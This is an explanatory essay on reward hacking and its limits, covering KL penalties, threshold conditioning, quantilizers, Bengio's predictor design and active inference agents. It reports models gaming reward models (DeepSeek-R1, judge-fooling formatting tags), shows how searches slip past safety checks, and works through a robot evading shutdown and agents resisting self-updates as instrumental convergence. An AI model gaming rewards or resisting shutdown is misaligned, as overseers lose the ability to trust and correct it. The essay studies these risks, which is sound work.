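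A KL penalty can still prevent a good deal of harm. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using a language model of the same size as the judge. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent while the judge's scores kept rising. In similar runs with a smaller model, the answers filled with brackets and invented formatting tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. A KL penalty brought the larger model's accuracy to 55.5 percent. When a rule checked the answers directly, the penalty made almost no difference: accuracy was 72.4 percent with it and 72.9 percent without it. The penalty helped only where the reward was easy to exploit, and there, penalizing the size of the training gradient worked better, giving 67.8 percent. That method steers the model away from solutions where a tiny change to its weights alters the reward a lot.

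He et al. found a similar trade-off in an image generator trained to draw legible text. In 600 steps without a KL penalty, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but a separate measure of how much people like the images fell from 9.70 to 8.32. With β = 0.01, that measure was 9.89, but text accuracy reached only 0.86. Their own method applies the penalty only to the images that the proxy rates much higher than two other reward models do, about a tenth of the total. It also resets the reference model from time to time and rewards variety. It reached 0.92 on text accuracy and 9.75 on the other measure. The method depends on having other reward models that do not make the same mistakes as the proxy, a condition that Bakshi and Bose's human labels did not meet.

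### A case from a laboratory

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking during the development of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The final training stage ran for 1,700 steps and combined automatic correctness checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. With longer training on the learned rewards, the model exploited the helpfulness reward and got worse at complex reasoning.

This stage of DeepSeek's training kept most of the settings of an earlier one, which had a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. At that coefficient, a divergence of one nat from the reference carries a penalty of only 0.001 units of reward, and each replacement resets the penalty to zero. DeepSeek's developers protected against exploitation by restricting the learned rewards instead of relying on the penalty. They used learned preference rewards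 only in the final 400 steps, and they kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

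## Is conditioning on success milder than maximizing reward?

Conditioning on success is milder than maximizing reward if the base distribution succeeds fairly often. Conditioning can multiply the probability of any outcome, including an accident nobody foresaw, by at most one divided by the base distribution's success rate. If success is rare, this limit is too loose to help.

### A limit on every side effect

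Let O be the evidence and A any event, such as the delivery robot hitting a cyclist. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A given O) = P(A and O) / P(O) ≤ P(A) / P(O)

because A and O cannot occur together more often than A occurs. If the robot's habits lead it to hit a cyclist on one trip in a million, and it succeeds on one trip in ten, conditioning on success raises the risk to at most one in 100,000. The reward doesn't have to mention cyclists, and the designer doesn't have to think of them. Even in a random world, where an agent cannot choose its luck, the limit holds for a single decision, because it applies to the probability of each action.

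Threshold conditioning means conditioning on the proxy reward being at or above a fixed threshold. In the three-plan example, the ordinary plan scores 1, the good plan 3 and the exploit 10, and the base distribution has a 10 percent chance of producing a plan that scores at least 3. Conditioning on a score of at least 3 therefore raises the probability of the exploit tenfold, to 0.1 percent, and the agent chooses the good plan the rest of the time.

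The optimality variable is also evidence, so the same inequality applies to exponential tilting. The bound is tightest when the highest reward is subtracted from every reward. A "yes" then has probability exp(−9/β) after the ordinary plan, exp(−7/β) after the good plan and 1 after the exploit.

| Evidence | P(O) under the base | Largest possible increase | Exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
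| Proxy reward of at least 3 | 10% | 10 times | 0.1% | 2.99 |
| "Yes" at β = 5 | 17% | 5.8 times | 0.06% | 1.28 |
| "Yes" at β = 2 | 1.3% | 76 times | 0.8% | 1.38 |
| "Yes" at β = 1 | 0.03% | 3,300 times | 33% | −2.04 |
| "Yes" at β = 0.5 | 0.01% | 9,990 times | 99.9% | −9.99 |

The exploit always produces a "yes", so in every row its probability rises by the full amount the limit allows. As β falls, the other two plans almost never produce a "yes", so P(O) shrinks towards the exploit's base probability of 0.01 percent. Multiplying that base probability by 10,000 would make the exploit certain, so by the last row the limit rules out almost nothing.

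The KL divergence does not capture this difference because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, whereas the inequality limits the largest ratio. Conditioning on a score of at least 3 produces a policy with a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the base. A tilted policy with the same divergence, with β at about 1.03, uses the exploit 29 percent of the time.

The bar still has to suit the base distribution. In this example, any bar above 3 and up to 10 selects only the exploit.

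### Quantilizers

A designer who doesn't know where to put the bar can fix the success rate instead. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, ranks the options by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Because this conditions on an event with probability q, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. With q = 0.1, it gives the three plans the same probabilities as the bar of 3 does.

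Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee earns more proxy reward. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post on the result, states the condition as a rule that no option may become more than t times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The best policy then gives each option t times its base probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to one. This covers the top 1/t of the base distribution, so the policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Moving any probability to a lower-ranked option would reduce the expected proxy reward.

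The same limit applies to expected harm under any measure that is never negative. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times the expected harm of its base distribution. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the base distribution causes. *When to use quantilization* warns that in fully general autonomous tasks, even actions copied from people could have complex effects far into the future. Taylor's assumptions may better fit narrower tasks where performing slightly better than a person is enough.

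Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a robot chooses each of 100 steps from the top tenth of human choices, the limit for the whole sequence is 10 to the power of 100. The resulting sequence may be one that no person has ever produced, such as driving at a top-tenth speed at every corner for a whole day. If the robot instead ranks complete plans and chooses once, the limit stays at 10.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An option can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being selected is at most n times its probability in a single draw.

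### One bad sentence in a million

A comment by LawrenceC on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows how much thresholds and tilting can differ. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If all are equally likely at first, conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so the model produces the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 tries. The ordinary sentences it produces have an average reward of 99.5.

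LawrenceC thought it very tricky, if not impossible, to find a KL penalty that stops the model from repeating the adversarial sentence but still lets it optimize the reward. The numbers support this. Tilting gives the adversarial sentence a probability of one in 10,000 when exp(100,000/β) is about 100, so β is about 21,700. At that β, the best ordinary sentence is only 0.5 percent more likely than the worst, and the average reward of ordinary sentences rises from 50 to 50.04. At β = 10,000 the model writes the adversarial sentence 2 percent of the time, and at β = 5,000 it writes little else. Raising the average for ordinary sentences to 99.5 would require β = 0.5.

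The two methods respond so differently because they constrain reward differently. As another commenter, davidad, pointed out, threshold conditioning gives the policy closest to the base, in KL divergence, among those that always meet the threshold. Tilting gives the closest policy among those that reach a certain average reward, which is how Shlegeris described the KL-regularized objective. One enormous score can raise the average by itself, but threshold conditioning counts it the same as any other success.

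Clipping the reward removes most of the difference between tilting and conditioning on a threshold. If no sentence can score above 100, tilting at β = 0.5 also gives ordinary sentences an average of 99.5, and it produces the adversarial sentence about once in 5,000 tries. Thresholds do not protect against common bad outputs. If one sentence in a hundred were adversarial, about half of the sentences above the threshold would be bad.

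### Does tilting break useful correlations?

The discussion under the post began with davidad raising a different objection to reinforcement learning. davidad argued that human ratings are systematically wrong because people prefer an impressive but invented answer to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features that impress people tend to accompany the qualities they want. For example, answers that sound well reasoned are more often consistent with known facts. Filtering, which means generating outputs normally and keeping the highly rated ones, preserves this association while it optimizes. Reinforcement learning pushes the model to produce the impressive features alone.

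Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also produces a reweighted base distribution, so it need not be worse than conditioning. He argued that we can't say which method does more damage at a given reward without knowing how the overseer's scores relate to true value. He did not claim that the two methods produce the same policy.

The formula for the posterior supports him. Tilting and thresholds both change an output's probability according to its score alone. Among outputs with the same score, good and bad ones therefore keep their base proportions, and

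expected true value = Σ P(score) × (average true value of base outputs with that score)

The two methods can differ only in how often they produce each score. Tilting favours outputs with extreme scores, which helps if those outputs are mostly good. If they are mostly errors, as with the adversarial sentence, a moderate bar does better.

Erik Jenner illustrated davidad's concern with two correlated quantities, here called score and quality. If you draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest score, its quality is usually high too. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and its quality 1.6. Training might instead raise the score of every output and leave quality unchanged. Exact tilting, however, would raise quality by half as much as the score, as filtering does. Before giving this example,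 Jenner had admitted that he first agreed with davidad without considering the link between KL penalties and Bayesian inference, and that he had become much less sure.

Sam Marks gave a more detailed example, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model blends three components. One is aimed at both truth and persuasiveness, another only at truth, and the third only at persuasiveness. Training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the proportions of the blend. If the third component is the most persuasive, training uses it exclusively, and average truthfulness falls to zero. Filtering the original blend for persuasive outputs raises truthfulness, because some of the extra persuasiveness comes from the component aimed at both. But to match the trained model's persuasiveness, filtering would need a number of samples that grows roughly exponentially with the square of that persuasiveness.

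Marks noted that this model is too inflexible to represent the tilted distribution. Paul Christiano added that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from this kind of limit. Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures seen in practice, since those occur with best-of-n sampling too. So the objection applies to networks that only approximate the posterior, as all real ones do, but nobody in the thread could say how large their error is in this respect.

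Filtering may also seem safe only because people rarely do much of it. According to LawrenceC, reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences so unlikely under the base model that best-of-n would need about 10 trillion samples to reach them. He did not think choosing the best of 10 trillion samples would clearly be safe either. Rohin Shah expected conditioning to have more trouble with extremes, because it can reach a high score only by drawing more and more unusual outputs, whereas training can change how the model produces them.

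### Which condition does training impose?

An engineer can also condition a language model without filtering, by training it on texts labelled with human ratings and then prompting it with a high rating, much as engineers ask Decision Transformer for a high return. Supporters like this approach because the model keeps predicting a distribution of text instead of learning to steer towards favoured texts, which preserves variety. The engineer can also ask for a high rating that people regularly achieve, which approximates a quantilizer. But predicting text for every rating is harder than producing highly rated text, so performance tends to suffer, and the model still exploits the raters' mistakes more as the requested rating rises.

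Ordinary fine-tuning may also amount to conditioning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" in *Interactions with other approaches*, part of their work on predictive models. Under this hypothesis, the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, using the pretrained distribution with some extra condition, rather than an agent with its own aims. They think a KL penalty makes this more plausible. The collapse of variety during training is evidence against it, because the exact posterior would not lose variety in this way, and they take the collapse as a hint that there could be other differences.

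Even if the hypothesis is true, designers may not know which condition they have imposed. The condition is clear when the reward is 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise. But rewarding images that raters find beautiful could select for beauty, for the particular raters' tastes, or for a world in which someone sycophantic wants their approval. Training for helpfulness could similarly produce the condition "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both fit the rewards equally well, but they may lead to different behaviour in new situations.

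Hubinger and colleagues suggest a reward with a clearer meaning. People estimate the probability that an output has some yes/no property, and the logarithm of their estimate becomes the reward. At β = 1 the exponential undoes the logarithm, leaving

posterior(x) = base(x) × P(property given x) / P(property)

which is ordinary conditioning on the property as people judge it. If they would give the base model's outputs an average probability of 20 percent, nothing can become more than five times as likely.

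This interpretation depends on the temperature, β. At β = 0.1, the formula raises each probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all confirmed the property. One reader of the series suspected that KL penalties in practice are weak enough to resemble an update on 50 copies of each training example, which would correspond to β = 0.02. An output that people judge 90 percent likely to have the property would then count 190 times as much as one they judge 81 percent likely to have it.

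### Retraining on past successes

A model that imitates successful human behaviour cannot do much better than the best people. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks considers an agent that could surpass them. It first learns from human recordings, then acts, adds its own runs to the data and learns from the mixture. He distinguishes three ways to ask it for success. Requesting a fixed reward makes the agent a satisficer, which aims for "good enough". Requesting a percentile of past rewards makes it a quantilizer, which he favours. He least trusts sampling in proportion to exp(reward), which he calls "much more aggressive", because a very high reward can make an action probable even if it is rare in the data.

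Marks hopes that dangerous new behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice it and give it low ratings. One reader objected that a model might change its behaviour after a single enormous reward. Marks replied with an example in which one of 10,000 training runs is an exploit. That run would be among the 500 in the top 5 percent. A policy that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely. The reader doubted that the model would treat the exploit as so unrepresentative.

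Even without a sudden change, the limits on each round multiply together. Suppose an agent chooses among the three plans with q = 0.1 and, after each round, adopts its own behaviour as the new base distribution. The exploit's share grows tenfold each round, from 0.01 percent at the start to 100 percent after the fourth.

One of Marks's suggestions is to keep a fixed share of human recordings in the data, such as half. At half, the exploit in this example would take over in the sixth round instead of the fourth. Its share stops growing only if the agent's own runs make up less than a tenth of the data, because selection multiplies the exploit's share of those runs by ten. Otherwise, the scheme works only if people catch the exploit while it is still rare.

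### Predicting without a reward

The "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses inference in a different way. It conditions on recorded data instead of an invented success, so its formula contains no reward:

P(statement given data) = P(statement) × P(data given statement) / P(data)

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the 2026 version of the design. A neural network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, and separate code controls how the estimates are used. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division, with the outside code receiving the goal, making a plan and proposing actions.

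Two requirements are meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. Before training, the system marks most text as something somebody said. It reserves factual wording for measurements, proofs and computed results, and for hypotheses whose truth it has to infer. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why, and one possible explanation is that they are mistaken. Likewise, the Predictor treats a plea not to be switched off as evidence about its author instead of behaviour to copy.

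The other requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry in which relabelling future outcomes that are equally likely in advance must not change how training proceeds. In their example, a number moves up or down at random, and each published prediction influences the next move. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could still hold the number near zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that outside tests of a system's behaviour cannot easily confirm that its training meets this requirement.

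Their main theorem has a form similar to the limit on conditioning. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. "Dangerous" means that the system, even with a safety check in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an allowed amount. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result depends on whether C and R are small.

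For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1 percent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A shared cause could produce all the errors, for example if the network had learned to treat a certain kind of harmful reply as harmless.

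For C, the argument is that training won't favour dangerous Predictors if it never rewards effects on the world. With conditioning, one can estimate P(O) by sampling from the base distribution and measuring how often the samples succeed. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Red-teaming could show that a claimed value of R is too small, but it could not confirm that a small value is correct.

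### Choosing actions by their predicted success

The theorem covers the Predictor but not agents built on top of it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes such agents as a current research direction. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained how one could work. The outside code queries the Predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then uses the answers to choose an action.

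The predicted probability of success now acts as a proxy reward. Suppose that 1,000 plans each have a 50 percent chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 82 percent. Even if each estimate is unbiased, choosing the highest one systematically selects an overestimate. If some plans also get high estimates because the code defines success badly, the search will find those plans too.

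Safety checks face the same pressure. Suppose a check wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. A planner that ignores the check will get few harmful actions past it, but one that tries 10,000 variations of a harmful action will almost certainly find one that passes, if the errors are independent. Bengio raised this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview and compared it to jailbreaks. Part of his answer is that the system should also estimate how reliable its predictions are and reject questions it cannot answer reliably. This helps if the system can detect where its predictions are unreliable. But Bakshi and Bose's five reward models probably all learned the same mistake from human labels, and disagreement between them did not reveal it.

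*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves the definition of harm to the designers and concedes that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It argues that an imperfect definition is enough for its purposes because only the safety check and the analysis use it. But once an agent searches for actions that pass the check, the definition of harm has to withstand optimization too.

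*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a text predictor with no goals, memory or plans. A user asks for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that repeatedly queries a language model for ideas and runs code to carry them out. In one version of the story, someone runs the program, and it grows into a self-improving system. Although the predictor has no goal of its own, a program that pursues paperclips is a good answer to the user's question. The story is fiction and shows only that such an outcome is conceivable, but it correctly locates the danger in combining a request for the most effective plan with a willingness to carry it out.

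An agent could use the same predictions less aggressively. Instead of choosing the action with the highest predicted success, it could draw actions with probability

base(action) × P(success given action) / P(success)

where the base distribution describes, for example, what a careful person would do. This is conditioning on success in the ordinary sense, so no action becomes more than 1/P(success) times as likely. Overestimating one action's chance of success as 82 percent instead of 50 would make it at most 1.64 times as likely as it should be. For a task that the careful person completes half the time, the limit is a factor of two. For one that the person completes once in a million attempts, it is a factor of a million.

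## Do active inference agents escape reward maximization?

Active inference agents do not escape reward maximization. They have a distribution over preferred outcomes instead of a reward function, but the logarithm of that distribution works as a reward. At low temperatures, a competent planner maximizes that reward. At higher temperatures, the agent also gets a bonus for gathering information.

### Perception and planning

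Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains minimize a quantity called free energy. The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce what it observes. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability under that model. This probability is often too hard to compute, so the agent adjusts its beliefs to minimize an upper limit on the surprise:

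free energy = surprise + KL(belief, exact posterior)

The divergence is zero only when the belief matches the one given by Bayes' rule, so perception is approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is a 20 percent chance it rained overnight. It then sees a puddle, which appears 90 percent of the time after rain and 10 percent otherwise. The surprise of seeing the puddle is 1.35 nats. Free energy is 1.86 nats if the robot keeps its old belief, and falls to its minimum of 1.35 nats if the robot raises its probability of rain to 69 percent.

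To choose a plan, the agent has to evaluate observations it has not made yet. It predicts the outcomes of each plan and compares them with the outcomes it prefers. The expected free energy of a plan is

G(plan) = KL(predicted outcomes, preferred outcomes) + average entropy of observations given the hidden state

Researchers call the divergence the plan's risk and the entropy its ambiguity. Ambiguity is high when one hidden state could produce many different observations, which makes those observations poor evidence. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* compares an agent that avoids ambiguity to a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) analyses the standard scheme, in which each plan gets a probability proportional to exp(−G) and the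 agent takes the action with the highest total probability across plans.

"Surprise" has a different meaning in planning. An outcome is surprising if it is improbable under the agent's preferences, even if the agent fully expects it. A robot that prefers to be on time and knows it will be late faces a large surprise in this sense.

### The case for safety

Wen's proposal for safer artificial general intelligence combines active inference with language models. A language model writes out each part of the agent in plain sentences: how observations relate to the world, what actions do, what the agent prefers and what it assumes at the start. Many of these agents form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and preferences passed down from each level to the next.

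Wen expects the drive to avoid surprise to make agents robust in unfamiliar situations, where they would investigate unexpected observations. The same drive should make them corrigible (responsive to correction). Because an agent's beliefs and preferences are separate texts, people can read them and see which explains a decision. The agents also limit their own effort. Wen imagines one that notes it has spent 15 minutes and a million tokens on a puzzle and moves on to the next. An error in a low-level agent cannot spread unless a higher-level agent approves it.

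Only two of these features, the caution and the openness to correction, depend on active inference. An engineer could also give a reward-maximizing agent written goals, a token budget and a supervisor that must approve its actions. Wen connects the budget to the theory by treating the "model complexity" part of free energy as a measure of computation. But in the formula, that part measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior beliefs, not how much computing it has used. Wen acknowledges that research on the inner workings of language models casts doubt on the assumption that natural language makes a system transparent.

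Wen ran no experiments and describes the work as conceptual. Wen proposes using ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, to test how agents respond to human feedback mid-task and whether they drift from their original constraints.

### Turning preferences into rewards

The claim about caution can be checked with algebra. Write the preferences as

preferred(outcome) = exp(reward(outcome) / β) / Z

where Z is now the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, every reward function gives a preference distribution in this way. In the other direction, β times the logarithm of the preferences gives back the reward, up to a constant. Putting this into the formula for risk gives

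−β × risk = expected reward + β × entropy of predicted outcomes − β ln Z

The last term is the same for every plan, so an agent that minimizes risk maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus. Subtracting the ambiguity from that entropy leaves the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The full objective is therefore

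−β × G = expected reward + β × information gain − β ln Z

The delivery robot knows exactly what each route leads to, so its information gain is zero, and the probability of each route is proportional to exp(reward / β). This is the posterior policy with a uniform base distribution, which gives the lawn route a probability of 88 percent at β = 1. Under the standard scheme, the robot takes the most probable action, so it crosses the lawn every time.

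The uniform base removes a protection that other inference-based agents may have. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes deriving the prior over plans from expected free energy itself as a key move of active inference. That leaves no separate distribution describing ordinary behaviour. If the proxy rewards of the three plans (1, 3 and 10) define the preferences, an active inference agent assigns the exploit a probability of 71 percent at β = 5. The KL-regularized agent, whose base distribution made the exploit rare, assigned it 0.06 percent.

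### What better planning does

As β goes to zero, the information bonus becomes negligible next to the reward. Da Costa and colleagues analyze this limit for agents that know how their environment behaves and infer hidden states exactly. When planning one step ahead, the standard scheme chooses an action with the highest expected reward. Over more steps, it can fail to maximize expected reward because it scores fixed sequences of actions. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) also points out, these scores don't account for how later actions would depend on what the agent sees.

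If the agent in the earlier coin-naming example could take a sure 0.6 instead of guessing, the standard scheme would take it at a low temperature, because every fixed guess earns 0.5 on average.

A recursive version called sophisticated inference corrects this. It plans backwards from the last step, assuming the agent will choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. At zero temperature, this is the same as backward induction, the classical method for finding a reward-maximizing policy, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it is optimal over any finite number of steps. The agent therefore tosses the coin and earns 1. The other parts of expected free energy now only break ties between plans with equal expected reward, in favor of those with more varied future states and more informative observations.

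The standard scheme's shortfall is therefore a planning error, which better engineering removes. The shortfall doesn't protect against a bad proxy, because the agent still pursues the highest-scoring fixed sequence of actions it can find. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that planning with expected free energy requires two corrections to ordinary inference. One adds information-seeking, and the other turns inference about actions into the optimization of a policy. In three grid worlds, the full method outperformed versions that lacked either correction.

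### Are these agents risk-averse?

Defenders argue that the objective inherently favors caution. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* calls active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making" and recommends it where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery. In the paper's example, a T-shaped maze, one top arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A cue in the bottom arm reveals which one pays. The agent has two moves, and according to the paper it fetches the cue first because entering a top arm would be too risky.

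The formula for risk does not produce this preference. If the log preferences are 1,000 for the winning arm, −1,000 for the losing arm and 0 everywhere else, up to a constant, the average log preference is zero for both a top arm and the bottom arm. The entropies also match, because the agent is equally unsure in both cases about which side holds the money, so the risks are equal. The agent also learns where the money is from either move, so it can collect $1,000 on its second move whichever it chose first.

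An appendix to the same paper shows that a small change in the payoffs breaks the tie. If the middle of the maze costs $1 and the loss is $1,001 instead of $1,000, ordinary reward maximizers fetch the cue too. The defenders reply that tuning rewards by hand is difficult, especially in complex environments where small changes can have unexpected effects. They would rather use the true payoffs and rely on the objective to make the agent cautious. But the objective is linear in the log preferences, so the designer can only make the agent averse to a loss by making that loss very improbable in the preference distribution, which amounts to tuning a reward.

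Uncertainty can even make a plan look better. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to walk from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner, with ten agents for each of four kinds of preference. The agents either strongly preferred a single tile or spread their preferences over several, and they had either a target for each step or only the final goal. The agents with strong preferences and a target for each step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with only the final goal learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50. They sometimes gave a lower risk score to plans that failed than to plans that worked.

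The entropy bonus explains this. Suppose the preferences give the goal tile 92 percent and each of the other eight tiles 1 percent. Standing on a known wrong tile has a risk of 4.6, but a move that is equally likely to end on any of the nine tiles has a risk of only 1.9. A familiar route that reaches the goal on the fourth move passes through three wrong tiles, for a total risk of 13.9, while four of the uncertain moves total 7.6. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore. Another part of the agents' scoring penalized unfamiliar plans, but not always by enough to offset this drive, which is close to the opposite of the "natural" risk aversion that Wen expects.

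### Designing preferences

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Strong and spread-out preferences correspond to sparse and dense rewards, respectively, and step-by-step targets correspond to reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. They also argue that minimizing free energy does not by itself give an agent goals. Somebody has to supply them and can get them wrong. If designers specify that deliveries should be prompt but forget about the lawn, their preference distribution is a proxy for what they want, just as a speed reward would be.

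In larger applications, researchers commonly skip the design step and treat the environment's reward signal as an observation that the agent prefers. The agent then prefers observations that indicate success, whether or not it has succeeded. The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object would satisfy this preference as well as a real grasp. Defining preferences over hidden states avoids this problem only if the agent infers those states correctly.

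An earlier experiment that Da Costa and colleagues cite compared an active inference agent with a Bayesian reinforcement learner that used Thompson sampling. When the preferences were over outcomes, the two behaved similarly. When the experimenters removed the reward signal, both chose actions that gave them information.

### Curiosity as an incentive

The information bonus is the clearest difference from a plain reward maximizer, though a reward maximizer that plans for what it might learn also values information. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) explains that the standard active inference planner predicts the future as if it would never update its beliefs, so it would undervalue information if the bonus did not compensate. Wei proves a bound on how much reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and concludes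 that expected free energy approximates that policy.

The approximation can go wrong because the bonus does not depend on whether the information is useful. Learning the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so the agent will give up as much as 0.69β of reward to learn it. It will do this even if the answer is irrelevant to the task, in which case an ordinary reward maximizer would give up nothing. Wei notes that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task. An agent generally earns more ordinary reward when it is more certain, but it can earn the bonus only while it still has something to learn.

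This can help with safety. The earlier robot that did not know whether its owner minded tracks on the lawn had no reason to ask. An active inference robot at β = 1 would accept a delay penalty of up to 0.69 to find out. But it would value the answer just as much if it learned it by driving across the lawn and watching the owner's reaction. It would also have a reason to open a parcel to learn which of two equally likely items was inside. The bonus does not depend on whether the robot asks, experiments or pries, so any restraint has to come from the preferences.

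The bonus for gaining information also doesn't last. Da Costa and colleagues expect agents to explore until they have resolved enough uncertainty for their goals to dominate their choices. In a stable environment, an agent that has learned everything it can has only the reward left to optimize.

### Self-preservation and the dispute over the framing

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to describing agents in terms of active inference at all. He imagines a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot, because its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards doing so. One could also describe the lizard as "predicting" a constant body temperature and acting to make the prediction true, but Byrnes thinks this adds confusion and no benefit. He argues that if we opened the brain and found a textbook algorithm implemented line by line,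 someone who had named that algorithm would understand the lizard much better than someone who had talked about predictions.

Roman Leventov, who defends active inference, replied that it is the more general theory, with reinforcement learning as a limiting case. He argued that it defines words such as "goal" more clearly, as a belief about the future. He also thinks it applies to language models, for which he considers "reward" the wrong concept. He granted that a description of the actual algorithm is more precise, but still saw value in a general theory that supplies concepts for thinking about agency and corrigibility without inventing new ones for every design. This generality is a problem for the safety claim. Leventov himself counts a room with a thermostat and a heater as an active inference agent, so knowing that a system is one reveals little about whether it is safe.

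Leventov himself argues that active inference agents can show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The formula for risk shows how. Suppose a robot's preferences assign a probability of 99 percent to "parcel delivered" and 1 percent to "parcel not delivered". Its risk is 4.6 if it lets someone switch it off before the delivery, but only 0.01 if it evades the switch and delivers the parcel. Designers could make "stopped when asked" a highly preferred outcome, but they could also reward a reward-maximizing agent for it, and the outcome would be equally hard to specify well in both cases.

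Wen also predicts instrumental convergence, including self-preservation and bargaining over resources, and recommends watching for survival strategies among obsolete agents facing replacement. The examples are mild, such as an agent that recommends only gradual updates to itself to protect what it already does well. But arguing for smaller corrections fits poorly with the claim that avoiding surprise promotes corrigibility. Wen relies on human-readable preferences and auditable records to keep such behaviour in check.

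## When does staying close to the base distribution guarantee anything?

Staying close to the base distribution keeps a harmful outcome rare only if the outcome is so rare under the base that it stays rare even after the largest increase in probability that the agent's settings allow. Two short derivations give the size of that increase, which is enormous at the temperatures common in language-model training.

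### Two limits on any event

Suppose that the best option scores at most Δ more than the worst. The posterior multiplies each base probability by exp(reward / β) / Z. Because Z is an average of exp(reward / β), it is at least exp(lowest reward / β), and therefore

posterior(x) / base(x) ≤ exp(Δ / β)

The same limit applies to any event, including one the designer never thought of. It is looser than the 1/P(O) limit on conditioning, but calculating it requires only the reward's range and the temperature. For the delivery robot at β = 1, the largest possible factor is 7.4, but the lawn's probability rises by a factor of 4.5. To keep the factor below ten, β must be at least 0.43 times Δ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a value found in current training code, the factor can reach 485 million. There is no limit on the factor if the reward is unbounded above.

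A trained network is rarely the exact posterior, but an engineer can still estimate its KL divergence from the base. Suppose that this divergence is at most K, and that an event has probability p under the base and q under the new policy. Sorting all options into "event" and "no event" cannot increase the divergence, so

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) ≤ K

The terms q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − q) ln(1 − p) is never negative. This leaves

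q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1 / p)

With K = 10 nats, the simpler formula allows a one-in-a-million event to have a probability of up to 77 percent. It allows up to about 11 percent for an event with base probability e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44. Solving the first inequality exactly gives nearly the same limits, 76 and 10 percent. To keep the one-in-a-million event below 1 percent, K would have to be about 0.08 nats.

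The KL limit is this weak because a policy can use its entire budget on one rare event and otherwise behave exactly like the base.

### Long tasks

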